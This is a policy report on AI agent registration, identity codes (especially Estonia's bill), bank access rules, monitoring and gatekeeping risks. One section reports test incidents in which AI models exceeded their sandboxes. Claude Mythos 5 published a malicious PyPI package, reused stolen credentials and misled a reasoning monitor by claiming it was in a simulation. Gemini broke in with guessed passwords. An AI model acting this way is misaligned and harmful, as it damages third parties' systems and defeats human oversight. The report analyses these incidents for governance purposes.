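No sector yet clearly makes registration effectively mandatory for AI agents in general. Nobody has published the share of operators who refuse to identify their agents, so these judgments depend mainly on how many services refuse unidentified agents and what alternatives those agents have left.

| Activity | Cost of staying unidentified | Services closed | Workable alternative | Verdict |
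|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving money from a bank account | Identification may make no difference | Several of the largest US banks | Doing it by hand, or changing bank | A ban at some banks |
| Reading bank data | Loss of permitted access | Banks that block shared passwords | Approved data-sharing providers | Near mandatory at those banks |
| Trading shares | Moving to another broker | Schwab, unless the connection is approved | Robinhood, for some investors | Voluntary across the sector |
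| Paying by card | More risk of a declined purchase | No general refusal by Visa or Mastercard | An ordinary checkout page | Voluntary |
| Shopping and browsing | More blocks and bot checks | Varies by site | Other sites, or an undeclared browser agent | Mostly voluntary |
| Dealing with other companies' agents | More manual checking | Depends on the business partner | Contracts and ordinary company records | Voluntary |

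Reading bank data comes closest to requiring identification. At JPMorgan or Citi, an agent can get permitted access to a customer's balance only through a provider that the bank can identify. The operator can lawfully refuse to use one, but then its users must either share a password, which breaks the bank's rules, or copy the figures across themselves. Copying a balance once a month is easy, but it isn't a workable alternative for a budgeting service with a million customers.

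The choice of broker may matter more to the investors who use agents most than to Schwab's average client. According to PYMNTS, 37% of the heaviest AI users rely on AI more than on anything else to handle their finances. These investors could move to a broker that admits their agents, and if enough did, Schwab would have a reason to relax its rules. A customer with a mortgage, salary and direct debits at one bank would find it harder to leave.

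Card payments could change fastest because a few networks handle so many purchases. A shop that turned away unregistered agents would lose some sales to competitors, but if Visa or Mastercard required registration for every agent payment, operators would have almost no alternative. The network would still have to detect undeclared agents that enter a person's card number.

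## What do governments add to private pressure?

Governments can make registration cheap and easy to check without ordering anyone to register. Private schemes struggle with both, since an individual can't normally get a vLEI and few websites would trust a key that a hobbyist published on her own. Governments can also reduce the pressure to register, by forbidding banks to turn away software that their customers have chosen. No country appears to require registration of AI agents in general. Estonia has come closest to a national register. CPO Magazine's *Estonia Plans Digital IDs for AI Agents for Accountability Purposes* described its plan as the first concrete government proposal of its kind.

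### The number behind Estonia's plan

Every resident of Estonia has an eleven-digit personal code, the *isikukood*. Banks, pharmacies, schools and state registries all file their records under it, so two systems that exchange data can be sure they mean the same person. Ilves (2026), in *Built for Delegation*, compares the code to an address rather than a lock. It appears on invoices and class lists, and a stranger who learns it gains nothing, because logging in also takes an ID card or a phone, plus a PIN. (Ilves used to be the Estonian government's chief information officer, but was writing in a personal capacity.)

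Estonians also use the code to let other people act for them. An accountant files a company's tax return under her own identity, using rights that the company has granted her. A record shows who granted the rights, who received them, what they cover and when they end. The rights can be very narrow, and Ilves counts at least 191 of them for tax and customs alone.

These records have no entries for software. If the sales manager lived in Tallinn and asked an agent to prepare her tax return, the agent would have to log in as her. The tax office would see only the manager, and the agent could do anything on the site that she could.

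### From "AI ID codes" to one agent each

On 17 June 2026, Estonian Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed an advisory board's proposal to give agents official digital identities. The plan, described in the government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026), would let people, companies and organisations have agents with limited powers. An owner might let an agent view data but not change it, or draw up payments only below a certain amount. The government gave no start date and did not explain who would pay for an agent's mistakes, though Michal said it must be clear who is responsible.

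Under the design that Ilves described in August, a person would get a second code in the same format as the first, probably beginning with 9, and a separate register would link it to its owner. The code would not be tied to a particular agent, so the owner could run dozens of agents, or replace one with another, and keep the same code. Permissions would attach to it as they now attach to an accountant's code. This is more modest than giving software legal rights, which is what some newspapers took the proposal to mean.

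An agent's record would then stay with its owner even if she started a new copy, which would have cleared a record tied to an instance ID. But a bank trying to block one faulty agent might have to block all the software its owner runs.

By October the government had narrowed the plan. It now proposed to start with individuals only, allow them one agent each, and see how that worked before going further, according to Daily Baltic. Companies, which run many of the agents that book and pay for things, would have to wait. The ministry behind the draft gave other bodies 12 days to respond, according to *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026), an article in the Russian-language business newspaper Деловые ведомости.

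Cybernetica, the company that helped design Estonia's e-government, sent 11 pages of objections to the draft. It called the draft incomplete and contradictory, warned that it could be dangerous, and advised ministries not to approve it. By the deadline, no ministry had approved it, and the only government body that had was the State Chancellery. Arne Ansper of Cybernetica told the broadcaster ERR that an agent would need a way to log in and sign about as strong as an ID card, because the country's overall security could fall if people gave wide powers to agents with weaker protection.

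This objection is persuasive, but it applies more to the agent's keys than to its number. A code that works like the *isikukood* would not give access to anything by itself. An attacker would want the key the agent uses with it, especially if the agent keeps that key on a poorly protected laptop.

Estonia's data protection regulator has a separate doubt about what an entry in the register could prove, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Kratt Nation paper puts the AI agent’s leash in the receiving system*. An entry would tie a code to a person, but a shop would still need a record of her permission to show that she had approved a particular purchase.

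The cabinet still approved the bill on 12 November. According to Teige's *Estonia’s Code for AI* (2026), the bill would amend the Public Information Act. Its stated purpose is to make clear whether a person or an agent took an action, and to link the agent's actions to a particular person, Деловые ведомости reported in *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026). To become law, the bill must pass three readings in the Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament.

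### Could a service refuse an agent without a code?

Registration under the bill appears to be optional. Teige describes the bill as letting people register a code, and Daily Baltic described the October draft the same way. Neither mentions a penalty for using an agent without a code.

It is less clear whether a service could turn such an agent away. Published accounts of the bill mention no rule that allows or forbids this. If the final law has no such rule, a private company could probably refuse unregistered agents under its ordinary terms, as American banks already refuse outside agents. Public bodies have less freedom because Estonia's constitution requires them to act on the basis of law, but parliament or a ministry could later provide that basis in the rules for a particular service.

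A separate state project may therefore matter as much as the bill. The Estonian Information System Authority (RIA) is preparing rules and technical foundations for public services that deal with agents, including ways to verify an agent's authority, according to its *Reason Reserve / Aruait*. If the tax office accepted returns from agents only when it could check their permissions against the new code, the code would still be optional under the act, and the sales manager could file by hand. But an accounting service with 10,000 clients couldn't practically file by hand, so it would need every client to have a code.

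In *Kratt Nation*, an Estonian working group favours putting an agent's limits in the systems that receive its actions, ComplexDiscovery reports. A bank would then enforce the manager's €400 limit itself, and her money would be safer if the agent malfunctioned. The agent's own safeguards would matter less, but identifying the agent might still matter, because the bank would have to distinguish the agent's requests, which are subject to the limit, from the manager's own.

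A state code could also spread through the access model described earlier. If it cut the hobbyist's cost of registering from €50 to €5, she would register once 2.5% of her agent's value depended on it, instead of 25%. Websites would save money too, since they could check one national register instead of several private lists. Estonia could therefore unintentionally make it attractive for websites to refuse unregistered agents. It is also possible that hardly anyone would request the code, because no bank or shop would check it.

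### Compulsory registers for other kinds of AI

Article 49 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to register certain high-risk systems in an EU database before putting them on the market. These are systems for listed uses, such as hiring, education, credit scoring and border control. Public authorities must also register when they use such a system. Most of the database is meant to be public, but entries for policing and migration go into a restricted section, and systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers.

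Whether an agent belongs in the database depends on what it does, so an agent that ranks job applicants would normally be included and one that books flights would not, however independently it works. Each entry describes a product, including its provider, its purpose and the countries where it is available, so if 1,000 private employers use the same recruiting agent, the provider makes one entry. A rejected applicant could look up the product but couldn't find out from the database which employer's copy had rejected her.

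The Act's main duties for these systems were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in May to postpone them until December 2027. The database therefore can't yet show how well compulsory registration works.

China has required registration for longer. Since 2022, companies have had to file details with the government of any recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In 2023, China extended the requirement to similar generative AI services. These filings also cover a company's service, not each agent a customer runs.

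| | Estonia's agent code | EU high-risk database | China's algorithm filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in the register | A link between a person and a code for their software | An AI system for a listed use | An algorithm or AI service that could influence the public |
| Who registers | The user | The provider, and public authorities that use the system | The provider |
| Is it compulsory? | Apparently not | Yes, for listed uses | Yes, for services in scope |
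| Could an official use it to find the user behind a booking? | Yes, if the user had registered | No | No |

Only the Estonian register would let the airline find out who sent an agent. The compulsory registers are instead meant to let officials, and sometimes the public, see which AI products companies have released.

### What the United States is doing

American policy on agent identity consists mostly of technical guidance. In a February 2026 concept paper, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for government and industry, asked how an organisation should tell its AI agents apart, limit what they may do and keep records that link their actions to a person. NIST proposed building on the methods companies already use to log in people and software. It also launched a wider initiative on standards for agents that month.

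NIST can't order companies to follow its guidance. The concept paper was also mainly about agents inside an organisation, where managers decide what software to run. An airline has a harder problem, because the agents on its website belong to strangers.

Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, has called for AI agents to have digital identities. An intelligence agency could introduce them for its own AI agents by internal order, since it controls both the agents and the systems they access. His call is a sign of what the government may want from its suppliers, but it doesn't require anyone else to adopt digital identities.

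Bank supervisors may have a more immediate effect. They are asking banks whether they can track and audit the decisions of AI agents, and how they would shut those agents down, according to ComplexDiscovery. Although these questions are not rules, a bank that cannot answer them well can expect more. It may find that the easiest way to improve its answers is to buy only from operators that provide detailed logs.

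### Four ways to harden a voluntary scheme

A government can make it costly to stay out of a voluntary scheme, most directly by requiring its own suppliers to take part. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", and agencies later received instructions to write these into contracts. Developers that did not want federal business could still ignore the principles. Britain's Cyber Essentials, a voluntary security certificate for organisations, is closer to registration. Since 2014, the government has required it from suppliers bidding for certain contracts that involve sensitive data.

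Agencies could demand signed identities or activity logs for agents in the same way. Other customers would probably get these features too, because a software company that has built them for one large buyer can offer them to everyone at little extra cost. The effect would be weakest for hobbyists and small firms that never sell to the state.

Lawmakers can also protect participants from liability. Under a Texas law that took effect in January 2026, a company has a defence if it finds its own violation through an internal review and substantially follows NIST's voluntary risk framework for generative AI, or another recognised framework. The penalty for a violation that a company can't put right is up to $200,000, so complete protection would be worth $10,000 to a company that saw a 5% chance of paying the maximum. This works like an insurance discount from the state. The Texas defence is worth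 much less than that to most operators, because the law mainly bans deliberate misuse, such as building a system to encourage self-harm. A similar defence against claims for agents' ordinary mistakes would give operators a much stronger reason to register.

Courts can harden a scheme with no new legislation, by treating common practice as evidence of what a careful person would do. In *Trimarco v. Klein*, decided by New York's highest court in 1982, a tenant had been badly cut when a glass shower door broke. The landlord had installed ordinary glass in the 1950s, and no law required him to replace it. But landlords had since commonly begun to use safety glass, and the court held that a jury could take this practice into account when deciding whether he had been negligent. (It ordered a new trial because the first jury had also heard about a law that did not apply.)

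A lawyer can cite common practice in such a case, though a jury must still decide whether the practice was reasonable. If most travel companies had outsiders monitor their agents, a company whose unmonitored agent caused a loss would have to explain why it hadn't done the same. This pressure grows as more companies take part, so it would reinforce unravelling but could hardly start it.

There is no settled example involving AI agents. *Trimarco* concerned an injury, and courts are often less willing to award damages for carelessness that costs someone only money, as forty unwanted plane tickets would. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* predicts that American courts will soon have to address personal injuries caused by autonomous agents. It argues that developers should not escape responsibility merely because the exact way an agent caused harm was new or obscure. If courts agreed, operators would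 have more reason to keep evidence of their precautions.

Finally, regulators can use private standards to decide who has complied with a law. The EU's AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems, such as accuracy and human oversight. The European Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC, two private standards bodies, to work out the technical details. Once the Commission accepts a standard and publishes a reference to it, a system that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. A provider may use another method but has to show that it works. A large company can afford to do that, but a small one will usually find it cheaper to follow the standard. If a future standard included signed identities for agents, many providers would adopt them even though the law allowed alternatives.

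These methods can also combine. NIST could turn its work on agent identity into a finished framework and still describe it as voluntary. Agencies could then write the framework into contracts, a state could offer protection to companies that followed it, and a court could hear evidence that most of the industry had adopted it.

### When the law limits refusals

Laws can also protect people who would otherwise have to accept a gatekeeper's terms, as Italy does by making insurers accept every driver. For AI agents, the closest model is open banking. The EU's second Payment Services Directive, which most of Europe has applied since 2018, gives customers the right to use outside companies to read their payment accounts and start payments. The bank can't require the outside company to sign a contract with it first. It may block the company only for documented reasons related to unauthorised or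 fraudulent access, and it must report the refusal to its regulator.

Suppose the sales manager banks in the EU and her agent works through a licensed payment company. Her bank couldn't block that company just because it prefers that she use the bank's own assistant. She would usually still have to approve the payment, for example on her phone, so the directive doesn't give her agent unrestricted control of her money.

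The right belongs to licensed or registered companies, which must also identify themselves to the bank with a digital certificate. The EU therefore prevents banks from setting their own conditions by imposing a public one. This works well for an established payment company, but a hobbyist whose agent runs on her laptop gets no separate right of access for it and would have to go through somebody else's service. In November 2025, EU negotiators agreed on a new regulation that will replace much of the directive and ban more of the obstacles banks create for outside companies.

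American customers have weaker protection. In 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) finalised a rule requiring banks to share a customer's account data for free with companies the customer had authorised. Banks sued, and the CFPB under new leadership decided to reconsider the rule. In October 2025, a federal court in Kentucky blocked the bureau from enforcing it in the meantime. Without an enforceable rule, access depends largely on what banks and data companies agree to. In September 2025, for example, JPMorgan reached a deal under which the data company Plaid would pay for customers' data.

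Even in full force, the American rule would not have overturned the bans of October 2026, because it covered access to data and would not have required a bank to let an outside agent log in and transfer money. A budgeting agent would have gained a firmer right to read its user's balance, but an agent that pays bills would still have needed the bank's permission.

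## How much safety would agent registration and monitoring add?

Registration would mainly help people respond after an AI agent has caused harm, because they could look up whom to contact. Monitoring can prevent harm, but only if somebody recognises the problem and stops the agent in time. In 2026, models from Anthropic, Meta and Google entered other companies' systems during security tests, and a register alone would probably not have prevented those intrusions. Nobody knows how much either measure would reduce the total harm from agents. Careful operators are probably the most likely to register voluntarily, so a voluntary register could look much more effective than it is.

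### What proponents expect

The fullest case for agent IDs comes from Chan and colleagues' papers on IDs and infrastructure. In one of their scenarios, a user starts an agent to make scam phone calls. The agent creates sub-agents, possibly at several AI companies, that place the calls through a phone company. If the phone company records every sub-agent's ID, and each ID links back to the original agent, police can follow the links to the user. Chan and colleagues concede that police might also trace the sub-agents through their internet addresses, so IDs may only save time.

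Tracing works only if the phone company requires an ID and the AI companies keep logs that connect it to a customer. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends giving each running copy of an agent its own ID and recording its actions and its messages to other agents. *How to Count AIs* points out that a court can't consider whether anyone was careless until it knows whose agent acted.

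An ID could also help people stop a faulty agent. If an agent floods discussion forums with spam, each forum can already cancel its access, but the agent can carry on elsewhere. With a common ID, the forums could all report the same agent to its operator, which could shut it down. This would require signed credentials that services check and an operator that responds to reports. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends credentials that expire, cover only specific powers and can't be transferred by the agent. It also recommends new attestation whenever the underlying model changes.

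A register may name a faulty agent's operator, but it doesn't list the services the agent has used. Warning everyone the agent has affected therefore requires a log of its contacts, which has to come from monitoring or from an operator willing to search its own records.

Finally, pooled incident reports could keep one company from repeating another's mistake. Chan and colleagues suggest in the infrastructure paper that confidential reporting, as in aviation, would make companies worry less about their reputations. They also want reports from the websites and other agents that an agent interacts with, since no company can watch an agent that a user runs on her own computer. An ID would make such a report more useful, but someone who encountered an anonymous agent could still describe what it did.

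IDs are of little use until many services recognise them, but the infrastructure paper notes that a system for reviewing or undoing an agent's actions is useful even if few others adopt it. An operator that mainly wants to keep its agent from buying forty plane tickets would therefore gain more from a review step than from a registration number.

### One intrusion during a security test

Anthropic reported three incidents on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and found a fourth in August. Gold's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* reports that a Meta model exploited a weakness in another company's system. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) describes intrusions in May. The tests all involved the same outside company, Irregular. The models were supposed to break into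 fictional systems, but they mistakenly had internet access and reached real ones.

In the incident that worries Anthropic most, its model Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software. In about an hour, 15 real systems installed and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used login details from that system to get further into the company's systems. PyPI's automatic defences removed the package.

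A register would not have prevented this. Anthropic believed that the model was working offline, so it had no reason to register it for dealing with strangers. The model didn't present itself to PyPI as an agent either. PyPI could have made the attack harder by demanding proof of identity from everyone who publishes software, including human programmers. But an identity check at one service does little if the next service has none. When one email provider demanded a phone number, this delayed the model only until it switched to a different provider.

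If the package had carried Anthropic's name, PyPI could have alerted Anthropic as soon as it removed the package. The security company could not have used a register in the same way because, according to Anthropic, the affected organisations had not detected the intrusions. A register also would not have identified the owners of the 15 systems. That would have required PyPI's download records or the log of what the model did.

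Attestation might have prevented the intrusion if it had covered the test machine's network connections. A signed report on those connections, checked before the test began, could have revealed the open route to the internet. A statement that the machine was running Claude Mythos 5 would have been accurate but would not have helped. Anthropic lists careful checks of every such route among the measures that might have prevented the incidents. A report on connections would not have helped in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute. Testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and it took unauthorised actions, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

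Live monitoring had the best chance of stopping Anthropic's four incidents. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, which gave a monitor plenty of time to intervene. In September, Anthropic reported that its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught the behaviour in these cases. Another kind of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it also accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. Anthropic was testing its own tools on incidents it already knew about, so the results may overstate how well the monitors would catch new ones.

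### Would an outsider have noticed sooner?

Anthropic already had the evidence, so sending an insurer a copy would have helped only if the insurer had read it sooner or more carefully than Anthropic did. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company, was "taken aback" by how long the AI companies took to notice such behaviour (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*).

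The volume of data makes monitoring difficult for anyone. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test runs and found three incidents within a day, but it left out the records that contained a fourth. A second search of 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million, about 2%, for Claude to examine more closely, and found no further cases of similar severity. An insurer that received a feed of that size would also have to rely on AI to read it, and its AI could make the same mistakes.

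An outsider may be more useful in interpreting an incident. In July, Anthropic described its cases as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. By September, it had concluded that the models had behaved recklessly and reasoned in a biased way, and it regretted relying so much on their stated beliefs. Google still says that Gemini's intrusions were not misalignment. Anthropic has since given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access to conduct its own investigation.

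### Sharing reports and tracing strangers

The way Anthropic found its first three incidents is good evidence for sharing reports. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic began searching its own records two days later, had identified the three incidents by 24 July and notified the affected organisations on 27 July, all without needing a register of agents.

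An earlier warning might have prevented some of the other intrusions. Anthropic's fourth incident took place in January. If somebody had noticed it then and told Irregular's other customers, Google might have checked its tests before May. But Anthropic didn't find that incident until August, and companies can't pool reports of incidents that nobody has noticed.

Pooled reports also need checking. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a public incident monitor that appears to list the Meta case twice, in summaries written by AI. One entry, *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026), says the model altered another company's systems, while the other, *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026), reports no damage. An insurer using this data could count one incident as two and still not know how serious it was.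 The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), but it didn't know whose agent was responsible. OpenAI came forward five days after that disclosure, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. If the agent had signed its traffic with an ID, Hugging Face would have known whom to call, but an agent that has broken out of a test environment can't be relied on to sign its requests.

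*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to trace agents that never registered. An investigator puts an unusual phrase, such as a made-up reference code, where the agent will read it. The agent passes the phrase to the AI model it runs on, and the company hosting the model searches its logs from a short period for the phrase. The matching entry leads to a customer's account. If the operator isn't trying to hide, this finds the right session almost every time. If the operator rewrites incoming text to remove such phrases, the investigator can instead use a distinctive combination of topic and style that the agent needs for its task.

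This method could do much of the tracing that a register would, without making every operator identify itself in advance. It works only if the victim notices the agent and the model company keeps logs and cooperates. It can't trace an agent whose operator runs the model on its own computers, but such agents are also the easiest to keep off a register.

### What a valid identity leaves open

A registered agent can be as easy to hijack as an unregistered one, which was Cybernetica's objection to Estonia's plan. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes a more ambitious form of registration that ties an agent to legal documents setting out its authority. Software would check certain actions against those documents before the agent took them. These checks could prevent harm, but the register entry would mostly help show whose limits applied.

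Attestation can show which model an agent uses, but not how the agent will behave. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer Claude models. A website that knew the model could therefore better estimate the risk, but couldn't predict what the agent would do on a particular visit. In another real incident, an unreleased Claude model stopped its attack once it identified its target as real. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the record of that incident, it usually continued the attack.

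Monitoring has a similar weakness, because it depends on the monitor interpreting the evidence correctly. Frontier models have also become harder to oversee, and Anthropic says improving its monitoring gets more difficult as models advance.

Criminals can avoid registering or use somebody else's identity. Gemini got into the three companies' websites with passwords it had guessed or found in public places, so the companies' records may have pointed to the owners of those accounts. Someone who steals an operator's signing key could cause the same confusion on a larger scale. Chan and colleagues warn in the paper on IDs that relying too heavily on them could lead to false accusations against people who lack the expertise to defend themselves. A registered operator could also lend its ID, or buy something for someone who couldn't get one, as an adult might buy alcohol for a teenager.

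Loosemore's recommended limits on actions, such as a €400 cap, still work in all these cases because they don't depend on knowing whose agent is asking.

### When a register only relabels harm

A register can fill with careful operators without reducing total harm. Suppose 800 careful operators each cause €100 of harm a year and 200 careless ones each cause €1,000, and all do the same amount of business. If only the careful operators register, the average unregistered operator causes ten times as much harm as the average registered one. A regulator might conclude that registration cuts harm by 90%, but total harm is €280,000 both before and after registration because nobody has changed their behaviour.

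| What happens when the careful operators register | Harm from registered operators | Harm from unregistered operators | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else changes | €80,000 | €200,000 | €280,000 |
| Registered operators cause 20% less harm | €64,000 | €200,000 | €264,000 |
| Services refuse unregistered agents, and half of the careless operators' business moves to careful ones | €90,000 | €100,000 | €190,000 |
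| Careless operators register too, but behave as before | €280,000 | €0 | €280,000 |
| Services relax their own checks on registered agents, which then cause 50% more harm | €120,000 | €200,000 | €320,000 |

Making the careful operators more careful would reduce total harm only slightly here, because they cause less than a third of it. Even if monitoring cut their losses by 30%, as it did for volunteer drivers, total harm would fall by less than 9%. Moving half of the careless operators' business to careful ones would cut total harm by 32%. But if services refuse the careless operators and they move to websites that don't check operators, total harm stays at €280,000.

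A register can help a service screen out careless operators only if joining is harder for them than for careful ones. Giving a name and address is equally easy for both. If a payment network required only that, most careless operators would probably register and carry on as before. They might even be keener than careful operators to get a badge from a certifier that checks very little, which would help explain why the websites certified by TRUSTe were less trustworthy than others. Requiring good test results or a clean incident record would separate the groups better, provided that an operator with a bad record couldn't rejoin under a new name.

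In this example, a purely voluntary register does the least good. The large reductions come from putting pressure on operators who did not volunteer, either taking away their business or making them behave better. Letting unidentified agents keep some access, as Chan and colleagues recommend, protects people with good reasons not to register but also leaves careless operators with some of their business.

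Misplaced trust, listed in the table's last row, is also a real risk. A shop might waive its spending cap for registered agents because registration sounds like a safety check. Chan and colleagues raise a related problem with tools for undoing an agent's actions. If users can easily reverse a bad purchase, they have less reason to supervise the agent, and the shop bears more of the cost.

### How to measure the effect

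There doesn't seem to be any study of agent registration or monitoring comparable to the research on drivers. Chocron and colleagues, for example, tested whether their method finds the right account, but not whether finding it reduces harm. Anthropic's tests show which monitors would have caught known incidents, but they can't show how often operators would have changed their behaviour because an outsider was watching.

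A convincing study would measure harm from all agents, registered or not, because comparing registered agents with unregistered ones would mix the effect of registration with differences in who registers. A payment network could require registration in a few randomly chosen regions first, then compare fraud and mistaken purchases per million transactions there with those in other regions. Randomising regions would be better than randomising individual operators, because each operator's decision to register can change how shops treat the rest. Researchers would also have to count losses on other payment networks, in case agents refused for not registering had moved there.

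A randomised trial of monitoring would have to measure losses the same way for monitored and unmonitored operators. Otherwise, monitoring might appear to increase harm only because it uncovers incidents that would have gone unnoticed.

Response times would be easier to measure than total harm. Researchers could record how long it takes to detect an incident, identify the operator, stop the agent and warn the people affected. Anthropic notified the organisations in its first three cases three days after finding the incidents, but it took about seven months to find the one from January. An ID could have saved Hugging Face several days of uncertainty about whose agent had attacked it, but it would not have helped Anthropic find the January incident sooner, because nobody knew there was an agent to identify.

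## What are the governance risks, and can they be reduced?

Registration could make AI agents safer and still leave people worse off, because whoever controls registration or access gains power over everyone who needs it. Gatekeepers could refuse operators without giving reasons, favour their own agents, set requirements that only large companies can afford, or keep a record of what each user does. Workable safeguards exist for much of this, but some of them conflict. For example, hiding a user's name protects her privacy but makes it harder for people harmed by her agent to get compensation.

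### Refusal without a reason

An operator can fail to get onto an important list and never learn why. In July 2026 Cloudflare merged its signed agents into a wider category of approved bots, according to Cloudflare's *Verified bots*. If the software company behind the sales manager's agent applied and Cloudflare turned it down, the company would see only the word "Rejected" and would have to ask customer support for the reason. Cloudflare lists grounds for removing a bot, such as security flaws the operator hasn't fixed, but mentions no independent appeal.

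Cloudflare's list matters this much because so many websites rely on it. In July 2025 the company began blocking AI crawlers (programs that collect web pages for AI companies) by default, as Radsch (2025) described in *Cloudflare Wades Into the Battle Over AI Consent and Compensation*. Website owners can change the setting, but many probably leave it alone. Tech Policy Press' *Cloudflare's Troubling Shift From Guardian to Gatekeeper* objects that Cloudflare alone decides which bots to block.

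Putting a government in charge doesn't guarantee a fairer procedure. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan et al., 2026) describes a Chinese national system, due to launch in the third quarter of 2026, that links agents to people whose identity the state has checked. Government agencies can ask for a person's agents to be blocked. He, Shan and colleagues, some of whom work for the bodies that run the system, acknowledge that they haven't settled which agencies may ask or how the person could appeal.

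Gatekeepers have a fair reason to say little about why they refuse an application. A spammer who learns which check caught him can adjust his software and apply again, and many appeals would come from people who deserved to be refused. But reviewing refusals needn't cost much. Suppose a register gets 10,000 applications, 8,000 of them honest, and wrongly rejects 2% of the honest ones while correctly rejecting 90% of the others. It would turn away 160 honest operators and 1,800 dishonest ones. If all 1,960 appealed, reviews at €50 each would cost €98,000, or less than €10 per application. The register could also give a general reason for each refusal, such as a signature that didn't match the published key, without revealing how it detects fraud.

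A US bill called the AI AGENT Act contains some of the most detailed safeguards. Senator Mark Warner introduced it in July 2026, and it was still before a Senate committee when the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reviewed it. The bill would give people the right to have agents act for them on large online platforms. The June discussion draft, Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), sets out what would happen if a platform refused an agent on security or privacy grounds:

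- The platform would have to tell the operator why.
- The operator would get time to fix the problem, provisionally 14 days.
- The platform would report the refusal to the FTC, and the public could read the report with personal and sensitive business details removed.
- The operator could appeal to the FTC, which could overturn a refusal that was arbitrary or that the evidence didn't support.

These rights would leave gaps. The platform could keep the agent out during the 14 days, which would cost a travel company earning €100,000 a year there about €3,800. The appeal clause sets no deadline for the FTC's decision. The draft also covers only consumer services with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers, so it probably wouldn't apply to Cloudflare, whose customers are mostly websites.

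People harmed by an agent may need to appeal too. IETF's *Agent Contestability Bindings* (2026), a draft technical standard, would attach the name of an appeal body, its procedure and its deadlines to an agent's permission before the agent acts. In the draft's example, a platform authorises an agent to suspend the account of Alice, who had no part in that authorisation. Software could show Alice where to complain and how the platform chose the appeal body, but not whether that body was independent.

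An appeal doesn't help someone who doesn't want to register at all, so she needs a way to get access without registering. An airline, for instance, could let unregistered agents search at a slower rate and ask the sales manager to confirm the purchase herself. Warner's draft doesn't guarantee such a route. It would give agents a right of access, but a platform could refuse any agent whose provider hadn't registered with the FTC.

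### When the gatekeeper has its own agent

A company that runs both a platform and an agent can present a commercial decision as a safety rule. JPMorgan is blocking outside agents while building its own tool for moving customers' cash, and Amazon wants to keep Perplexity's shopping agent out of its store, which earns money from advertising. An article in Lawfare predicts that large platforms will block software that conflicts with their aims. The evidence about the companies' motives is still circumstantial.

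Fees can shut out a rival as effectively as a ban. If a competing agent earns a €2 commission on each ticket and the platform charges every agent €1.50 per purchase, the competitor keeps only 50 cents. The platform's own agent pays the same fee, but that money stays within the company, so a rule requiring equal fees would achieve little.

Warner's draft deals with this by requiring fees to be reasonably proportionate to the platform's costs and risks. A platform that gave its own agent a special connection would have to offer competitors one that worked equally well. It also couldn't redesign the connection in a way that unreasonably undermined their access. The Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) says in a summary that users should be able to change agents freely and keep their access to certain platforms.

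Platforms can reply that compulsory access would help attackers. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine cites the attack on Hugging Face and asks how many more ways into a platform the bill might create. METR found that about 700 agents carried out that attack. The security concern is a good reason to let platforms set security standards, but not to let them apply those standards only to competitors. Under the draft, platforms would file their standards with the FTC, which would publish them.

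Competing registers would also weaken any single gatekeeper. Cloudflare has proposed a simple format in which a register is a list of web addresses where sites can find agents' public keys. Anyone could write such a list, and website owners could choose which to trust. But more registers can mean more paperwork for operators. If there are five registers and each website chooses two to trust, an operator has to join four to be sure that every site will recognise it. One membership would be enough only if registers accepted each other's members.

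Registers that compete for paying members may check them less strictly to attract them, as TRUSTe's record suggests. Warner's draft would stop the FTC from recognising a certifier that a single agent company or platform owns, controls or provides with most of its revenue. This restriction wouldn't exclude a certifier that depends on fees from ten clients and so has reason to avoid upsetting them, or one like AIUC, which sells insurance to the companies it certifies.

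An operator that leaves a register or an insurer should be able to take its safety record with it. Otherwise, other registers and insurers will treat a company with three clean years as a beginner, which gives it a reason to stay. Italian insurers kept customers with black boxes this way. The old register should sign the record, which should cover the whole period so that the operator can't leave out bad months. Rival insurers might have to wait a short time before receiving an insurer's scores, as Jin and Vasserman proposed for drivers.

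### What registration costs a hobbyist

The cost of registering falls most heavily on people who run one small agent. The hobbyist's agent is worth €200 a year to her. A domain name costs about €15 a year. If she spends six hours publishing a key, setting up signatures and applying for a listing, and values her time at €25 an hour, her first year costs about €165. Under the access model, she would register only if services that demanded it accounted for more than 82.5% of her agent's value. A travel company that needed 40 hours of an engineer's time at €80 an hour would pay about €3,200, so it would register once those services accounted for about 3.2% of its agent's €100,000 value.

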